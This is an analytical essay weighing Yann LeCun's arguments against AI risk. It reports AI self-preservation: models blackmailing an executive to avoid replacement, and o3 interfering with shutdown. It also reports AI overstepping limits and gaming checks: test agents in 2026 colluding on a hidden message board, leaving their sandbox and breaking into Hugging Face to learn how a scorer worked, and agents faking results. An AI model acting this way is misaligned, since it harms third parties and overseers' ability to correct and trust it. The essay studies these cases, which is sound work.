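None of these milestones marks the point where AI becomes dangerous. A system could attack power networks without being able to build a model car, or help make a pathogen without being able to practice law well.

Even the slowest forecast in the table is much sooner than Ng's hundreds of years. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that such AI would exist before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, their forecast implies a roughly 40% chance within 24 years.

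LeCun is right that optimists in AI have often been wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that he had heard people claim for 12 to 15 years that AGI was just around the corner. He thought it would take at least a decade and probably much more, so until 2034 nobody can fault his forecast for missing its date.

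Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Ng had shortened his own estimate from centuries to decades by April 2023.

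The AI Futures Project has also shortened its timelines quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected one in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the conclusion.

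Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who follows the field closely, was less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and said that a good plan should also work if the milestone comes later. That seems right, given how far the forecast moved in three months. But doubt about 2027 is not nearly enough to support Ng's argument, which only works if the chance of dangerous AI in the next few decades is very small.

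### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The November forecast rests mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR used an internal index that combines many tests into one score. The score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards. METR estimated that the new pace was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

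METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but said this figure was very uncertain. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace was 1.1 times the old one, AI alone had made progress only 1.08 times as fast. METR also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, which much research does not.

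Faster research may not sustain itself. If AI produces one improvement, and each improvement makes possible another 0.7 times as large, the improvements shrink and add up to about 3.3 times the first. If each is instead 1.1 times as large as the last, they keep growing. Both cases begin with an acceleration, so a single measurement of speed is not enough to distinguish them.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that people are still necessary. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks, while people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone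 on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

The post *2027* on the personal blog therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI rated a later model, Astra 6.2, "High" for self-improvement in November. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, "High" means roughly that a model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. Fully automated research belongs to the next level, "Critical". If the blog is right, OpenAI thought AI was already a great help to its researchers but could not yet replace them.

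### LeCun's turbojets

LeCun's comparison of AI with turbojets is about how engineers make a technology safe, so a forecast that dangerous AI will arrive soon doesn't refute it. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that engineers made jet engines reliable by refining designs over decades, not by discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. He said engine makers had no separate turbojet safety group because a better turbojet is also a safer one, and that the same would be true of AI. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), he said that turning on an untested superintelligent system would be like putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight. The magazine's editors added a note that trial and error in aviation had led to thousands of passenger deaths.

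LeCun is right that much safety engineering needs a real design, since nobody can find a weak turbine blade in an engine that does not exist. But in his own example, engine makers must also meet separate safety rules, which a government agency enforces. Before an engine can carry passengers in the United States, its maker must show regulators that the casing can contain a broken fan blade and that the most hazardous failures will be extremely rare.

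Safety work has also sometimes come before the machine. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, already had control rods to absorb neutrons, an emergency rod, and men standing by with a cadmium solution to pour over the pile. Manhattan Project physicists also calculated whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere before the first test in July 1945.

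The physicists understood fission well enough to calculate how a reactor would behave before they built one, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a trained network will do. This partly supports LeCun, because safety work with neither a theory nor a machine can easily go to waste. But researchers in 2026 have machines to study. LeCun has also done early safety work himself. In the same TIME interview, he said nobody had a good design for superintelligent AI, then proposed building fixed objectives into it as guardrails, an idea he had thought about for years.

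The comparison with aircraft fails if the first serious AI failure cannot be undone. After two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight in early 1954, the authorities grounded the fleet. Engineers tested a fuselage in a water tank, found metal fatigue, and designed later aircraft to avoid it. After a survivable AI disaster, an open-weight developer could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

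Suppose each of ten generations of AI has a 5% chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If people can recover from failures, they will probably have learned something useful by the end, but if they can't, they have a 40% chance of losing everything. LeCun calls it ridiculous to think that getting AI slightly wrong means death. Most mistakes will surely be survivable, but his plan depends on those mistakes coming first and on engineers learning enough from them to prevent the ones that aren't.

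### Checkpoints before a catastrophe

LeCun expects the small mistakes to come first because he thinks progress will be gradual. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI is "not going to be an event". He expects developers to build systems about as clever as a cat or a parrot, give them guardrails, and then build smarter ones. He says no one will get far ahead because breakthroughs spread quickly, as when others reproduced the Go program AlphaGo within three months. This makes a sudden takeover by a single company's AI less likely, but it also means that if one company builds a dangerous system, others will soon be able to do the same.

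Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a more general version, which they call the checkpoints for intervention argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down when it becomes a threat.
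3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply energy and chips, so it would have reason to preserve them. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to kill them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, mainly through misuse.

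Swoboda and colleagues object that relying on the later checkpoints means underestimating a superintelligence, which by definition far exceeds people in almost every intellectual skill, including planning and persuasion. They argue that it could earn money, break into weapons systems, copy itself to other computers, and make itself so essential to power grids or banks that switching it off would do great damage. This objection depends heavily on the definition. A system only somewhat more capable than people might fail at several of these things, and it would still depend on human-run chip factories. The later checkpoints are useful against such a system, though relying on them alone would be unwise.

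Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint, the decision to build, more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they build it and to agree not to. New abilities have sometimes surprised developers, and tools for explaining a model's internal workings can give plausible but false answers. Companies also have commercial reasons to play down danger. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies unwilling to stop then would stop when much more money was at stake.

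The argument's conclusion, that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, is also weaker than it sounds, because most of those who warn about one agree. The pause letter was itself an attempt to use a checkpoint. Anyone who finds Pinker's advice reassuring needs a reason to think every developer will follow it, including those who release weights. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* similarly criticizes the forecasters for barely mentioning open models in their scenarios.

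### How far AI moves while a law is being made

Gradual progress can still be fast. Suppose that the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, and that a law takes two years to pass and come into force. If *H* is the starting length, *t* the time that passes and *d* the doubling time, the new length is

H × 2^(t/d)

Two years contain six doublings, so the length grows 64 times. METR's figure for an early Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, the models would be handling tasks of 1,024 hours when the law took effect, about half a year of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

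| Doubling time | Growth in two years | From 16 hours to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64 times | 1,024 hours (26 working weeks) |
| 4.5 months | 40 times | 645 hours (16 weeks) |
| 4 months in the first year, 8 in the second | 23 times | 362 hours (9 weeks) |
| 7 months | 11 times | 172 hours (4 weeks) |

The AI Futures Project used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in April, and the average from 2019 to 2025 was about 7 months. Two years is also only a guess. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, long enough for three doublings at the fastest rate in the table. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, long enough for nearly ten doublings at that rate, or growth of about 1,000 times.

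The calculation assumes that the trend continues, but it could slow if money, chips or suitable training tasks run short, or speed up if AI accelerates its own development. The calculation also has the same limits as METR's figures, which count a task as handled if the model succeeds half the time. A 64-fold increase in task length also does not mean that danger increases by the same factor.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from task length. Nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2 after one doubling and 3 after another.

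The sum is still a good reason not to write a law that assumes today's abilities won't change. Legislators could instead pass a law early, with stricter duties that begin when models reach a stated level. They would then need a measure that companies cannot easily dispute. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed one for pacing development in November 2026. The measure is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's figures cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and agents has come from later stages, so a law tied to this measure alone could miss that progress.

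## The claim that machines will not seek power unless built to

LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain, but he thinks people will still be in charge because a machine will not want power unless somebody builds it to. He and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made this case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They described intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and said that it does not supply the goal. Animals try to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank, so people came to associate it with the urge to dominate. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems have no such instincts because they did not evolve, and concluded that intelligence "can serve whatever goals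 we set for it".

They supported this with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the only fights are occasional ones between males over females. LeCun and Zador thought the urge to dominate had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They expected people to turn AI into weapons, and imagined that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but they wrote that the robots would still be under human command.

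The examples show that a clever creature need not have an instinct to dominate. But people also seek power without that instinct, because power helps them get other things. One reader made this point in *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a discussion of a later post in which LeCun said that humans would remain the "apex species". The reader, who had run several companies, said he had never wanted to dominate anyone. He had wanted to do a good job and reach the goals he had promised his shareholders. A machine without instincts could seek power for the same kind of reason.

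### Russell's coffee robot

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that capable agents with very different goals will have the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An agent that trades shares and one that searches for a malaria cure will both do better if nobody switches them off, even if neither values survival for its own sake.

Stuart Russell's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. When LeCun shared his article on Facebook, Russell described the robot as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not. A human may switch the robot off on the way, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves her alone and 1 if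 it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

LeCun's answer was that designers would add a term to the objective to prevent this. If the robot loses *c* points for harming the human, pressing the button gives it 1 − *c*, so it presses only when *c* is smaller than *p*. A penalty of 1 or more always stops it. But the penalty covers only what the designers thought of. Suppose the chance of a switch-off is 1%, the penalty for harming the human is 5, and the robot can also lock her out of the kitchen:

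| Action | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switch her off | 1 | −4 |
| Lock her out | 1 | 1 |

The robot now locks the door, and if the designers penalise that too, it may trick her into leaving the building. LeCun could reply that designers should penalise any interference with the off switch rather than each method separately. That would solve the problem, but someone would first have to define "interference" precisely enough for a machine to measure it.

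The example shows that a goal *can* produce self-preservation, but not how often it will. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the Facebook discussion had addressed this. He thought both sides should have been debating the probability that seeking power is the best plan. He and several colleagues later proved theorems about this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the best for the agent's goal, avoiding shutdown is the best plan three times out of four. With 99 outcomes besides shutdown, it is the best plan 99 times out of 100. But developers do not pick goals at random, and a trained system may not follow the best plan for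 any goal. The theorems therefore give a reason to watch for self-preservation, but they do not show that any particular AI will have it.

### The Facebook exchange of 2019

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion. After Russell described his robot, Bengio asked LeCun for a response, and LeCun gave five:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself.
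- People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- They would have to be incompetent not to have a way of adding safeguards later.
- Any machine is open to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time with similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

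The point about delivered coffee is right for a single cup but not for a standing order to keep an office supplied. The claim about the second machine is doubtful because stopping a general intelligence is not a specialised task, since the defender has to anticipate whatever the attacker might try.

Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that an ordinary robot that killed people would risk retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots", and that an all-powerful one could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that it was the best solution in the problem as he had defined it, and that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador's point about retaliation deserved a better answer, because real agents face that risk. The forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* later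 developed a similar idea, using biology and game theory to describe how powerful agents can settle into arrangements other than conquest. That possibility is less reassuring if one side becomes much stronger than the other.

LeCun then compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build one. Russell answered that people do it all the time, citing social media systems designed to maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable, since the company had seen bad side effects and corrected them. Both were partly right, since Facebook made the kind of mistake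 LeCun had called stupid and then fixed it as he said people would.

Most of them conceded something. Zador agreed that value alignment, getting a machine's goals to match human values, was important and unsolved, but he thought a killer coffee robot was a very unnatural solution, like answering X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard, that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update them. Bengio granted that people have much more control over machines than over one another, because they can design and train a machine's objective, and he did not expect that machines would be able to defeat such efforts in the near future. Russell conceded the least, though he called it fortunate that Facebook had been able to reset its objective.

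LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was about accidents. He saw little risk that people would unintentionally build a system with a bad, unchangeable objective and enough power to threaten humanity. He wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving alignment, but that Russell would not.

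Bengio also worried that someone might unleash dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. The argument in the 2019 article does not rule out this danger, because a machine that serves whatever goals people set will also serve bad ones. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, considers deliberately malevolent AI the strongest argument against the sceptics. He lists among their objections the claim that drives for self-preservation and control have to be programmed in. In 2023, Andreessen similarly claimed that AI has no goals of its own.

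The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with LeCun's remark that discussing autonomous machines without a design for one was "arguing about the sex of angels". He published a design himself less than three years later.

### A machine that minimises a fixed cost

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that pairs a world model with a cost, which judges the results that the model predicts. He calls the cost a measure of the agent's "discomfort", and the agent acts to keep it low. In simplified form, the agent repeats these steps:

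1. It turns what it perceives, *x*, into a summary of the current state: s[0] = Enc(x).
2. It imagines a sequence of actions a[0], a[1], and so on, and predicts each new state: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
3. It adds up the cost of the predicted states: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
4. It adjusts the imagined actions until F is as low as it can get it, carries out the first one, and starts again.

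The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers fix in advance. TC is the critic, a trained component that estimates the intrinsic cost of what will happen later. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum of separate drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

One drive might raise the cost when the battery runs low, and another when a nearby human is in pain. In interviews, LeCun has spoken of guardrails, which would be further terms of this kind. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things that raise the intrinsic cost.

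A coffee robot of this design would predict that pressing the button harms the human, find that a guardrail heavily penalises this outcome, and choose another plan. It would make this check while planning, before it acts. This is an advantage over language models. Their developers train good behaviour into the same weights that produce the rest of a model's output, and users can sometimes get around this training with prompts.

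LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the agent drift towards bad behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with his 2019 view that people must be able to correct an objective whenever bad effects appear. People could retrain the critic, but its main job is to predict the intrinsic cost, including any mistakes in it. A component called the configurator sets the weights u₁, u₂ and so on for each task, and a guardrail with a weight of zero does nothing. Safety terms would therefore need weights that the configurator cannot change, but LeCun's formula includes no such exception. If a developer published the whole system, anyone who downloaded it could also delete the guardrails.

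### What to write in the cost

The most detailed criticism of the design is *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which the safety researcher Steven Byrnes published in May 2023. Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to controllable and even kind machines, but he says somebody must first work out what to write in the intrinsic cost, which LeCun covers in a few sentences.

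LeCun suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives, and Byrnes argues that all three work against human control. A machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. One that dislikes pain has a reason to gain power over people who might cause it, and a curious one has a reason to avoid depending on people for new things to explore. Designers could remove these drives, but Byrnes thinks the machine may not work without curiosity. Even without these drives, a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell leads to the same sub-goals.

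LeCun also suggests drives that make human joy pleasant for the machine and human pain unpleasant. He does not explain how to build them, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People might watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for whether humans nearby are happy, in pain or praising the robot. Designers would train a neural network to predict these scores, freeze it and install it in the cost module. Byrnes points out that the machine could then get a nearly perfect score by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they thanked it. It might also discover that films with certain odd textures get very high scores from the network, and be motivated to watch them all day.

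The reasoning behind both examples is serious, even though they sound silly. A planner searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find any mistakes the scoring network makes. The critic has the same weakness when it judges plans unlike anything in its experience. Machine-learning researchers do not know how to make a network reliable on unusual inputs chosen to fool it, and here the machine itself would be choosing the inputs.

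Byrnes admits he is guessing at what LeCun has in mind, and LeCun may have a better idea. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the design that might deal with his objections. But in 2019 LeCun said "simple terms in the objective" would be enough, and to defend that claim he needs to write down at least one such term that holds up under this kind of scrutiny.

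Bengio makes a related objection in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He imagines an AI with a main goal and a written safety specification. If the AI can easily achieve the goal without violating the specification under any interpretation, there is no problem. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will probably find one that follows the letter of the specification but not its spirit. Lawyers find such loopholes for companies, and legislators keep patching the law in response. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch the instructions of a machine cleverer than the best legal team.

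He also questions whether machines have only the goals people give them. In deep learning, engineers design how a system learns, not what it does, and what it learns is so complex and opaque that engineers cannot easily rule out hidden intentions. LeCun could answer that his design avoids this problem because its designers write the basic drives in directly. That works for a drive as simple as keeping a battery full, but if designers have to train a network to recognise human suffering, they are again relying on something they do not fully understand.

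### Laws and upbringing

LeCun had already answered such worries in general terms in 2019. He said that humanity has been dealing with misaligned values for thousands of years. Parents teach children how to behave, laws give adults reasons not to steal, and societies shape the behaviour even of companies and governments, which are far more powerful than any person. These methods are imperfect, but they work well enough for people to live together. He argued that machines should be easier, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas people can only be taught, rewarded or punished. He accepted that control over companies and governments occasionally fails, and called that a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

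This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that alignment must be perfect. But laws work partly because no single person is stronger than everyone else combined, so one badly brought-up adult can do only limited damage. Bengio made a similar point at the end of the exchange, writing that as agents become more powerful, they can exploit gaps in the rules more easily, each gap does more harm, and people have less time to react. Upbringing also relies on an inborn capacity for sympathy, which most children have but nobody knows how to write into a cost function.

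When Bengio suggested that very intelligent machines might defeat human attempts to set their objectives, LeCun replied that people could build equally powerful machines to set the objectives for them. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to tell real images from those a second network produces. Bengio, whose research group had invented such networks, answered that discriminators tend to be biased and that training the image-producing network against a fixed discriminator does not work. LeCun's intrinsic cost would be much like a fixed discriminator.

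### Experiments with language models

LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems could not spontaneously depart from their tasks. That was fair at the time, but agents now choose their own steps towards a goal, so researchers can test what they do when someone obstructs them.

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which covered 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company and was instructed to promote American competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to protect itself or use the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs,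 GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, in 79%.

When the researchers removed both the conflicting goal and the threat of replacement, the blackmail almost disappeared. Instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not stop it. In one comparison, the rate fell from 96% to 37%. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

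Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The researchers had deliberately closed off milder options and placed the damaging secret next to the threat. Anthropic also said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI office assistant will blackmail someone. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want". Anthropic's study did have control conditions, which is one reason to take it more seriously than a single alarming transcript. It also shows that models from competing companies can take the same harmful action without being told to.

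A test by Palisade Research, a non-profit, looks more like Russell's robot. Its researchers gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they report that the interference vanished once the prompt said that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) still found some models interfering against explicit instructions, in up to 97% of runs. Ambiguity probably explains much of the behaviour, but a machine that resolves ambiguity by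 keeping itself running is what Russell was worried about.

Developers have also trained away much of this behaviour, which supports LeCun's view that people correct objectives when problems appear. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 to reason about rules against acting covertly. In their *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in its test. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and OpenAI and Apollo found that this accounted for part of o3's improvement. Models also still misbehave. GPT-6 Astra launched unrequested attacks in the UK institute's tests, and agents carried out real break-ins in 2026.

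### What the experiments say about LeCun's design

The experiments count against the claim that a machine without an evolutionary history will not try to protect itself. In the main blackmail scenario, a model might blackmail the executive because being replaced would defeat its goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. But many models also blackmailed the executive when the replacement would have pursued the same goal, so staying in place did not serve that goal. They may have been imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about people who fight to keep their jobs or their lives, so they can pick up self-protective behavior that evolved in humans. LeCun and Zador did not consider this route. It does not require the model to feel anything, and blackmail can do harm even when it is imitation.

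The experiments provide much less evidence about whether people could control a machine that minimises a fixed cost function, because nobody has tested one of comparable ability. LeCun called language models "intrinsically unsafe" in 2023, so he can accept all these results and argue that they show why his design is better. He may be right, but that would not make the language models already in use any safer.

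LeCun's design would also be closer to Russell's robot than a language model is. A language model may or may not pursue a goal consistently, whereas LeCun's agent would search possible futures for the one that best meets its objective, which is the kind of planning instrumental convergence describes. Its guardrails would have to be correspondingly good. Bengio, by contrast, said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives, according to the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). That would remove the coffee robot's reason to resist being switched off, but the robot would also no longer fetch coffee, and companies want AI that carries out tasks.

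LeCun's company could test his claim before its systems become powerful. It could put an early agent in a simulated building with an off switch, give the agent a task that the switch might interrupt, and see what the agent does about the switch when no guardrail covers it. The company could then add guardrails and let outsiders look for plans that get around them.

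## The 2026 agent break-ins: bad engineering or loss of control

In Anthropic's experiment, models blackmailed an executive at a fictional company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs the main site where developers share open-weight models. LeCun blames bad engineering, while people who worry about AI takeover see a small example of what they have been warning about. OpenAI has published an account of the break-in and let outside researchers study the agents' records, so both views can be tested against unusually good evidence.

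### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but it intended the agents to work alone and without the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw cannot be used to get the flag. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and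 discovered that they could leave one another messages on an internal server. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for several of its systems, and copied some private data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one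 of its models*, 2026).

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the right flags. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and got full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, but also says that the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

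Words like "concluded" refer here to what the agents wrote in their step-by-step reasoning. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because there were about 1,300 and most were extremely long, even though it was one of the two models involved. They warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents.

Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, acted against their users' intentions or faked results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).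 Not all 44 were break-ins, and faking a result is much less serious than breaking into a company.

### Whom LeCun, Bessent and Hugging Face blame

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI had meant to confine them in sandboxes, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He said the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He had "zero concerns" about what had happened. In Seoul on 12 October, he again called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

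The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also blames people. He told CNBC on 21 September that OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in, "not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). But he also wants the creators of AI to be liable for what they build. He had already told a House committee that this was the best way to guarantee safety, and that Congress should refuse the exemption he said they were asking for (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Amodei's proposal was narrower, a waiver for certain safety conversations between companies, though OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability.

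A columnist in the Argentine newspaper Perfil remarked that LeCun and Bessent share a diagnosis, but LeCun concludes that there is nothing to fear and Bessent that the companies must be held responsible. Bessent's conclusion follows more naturally, because there is a good case for making managers pay for harm they caused and could have prevented. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it could pay, and nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe.

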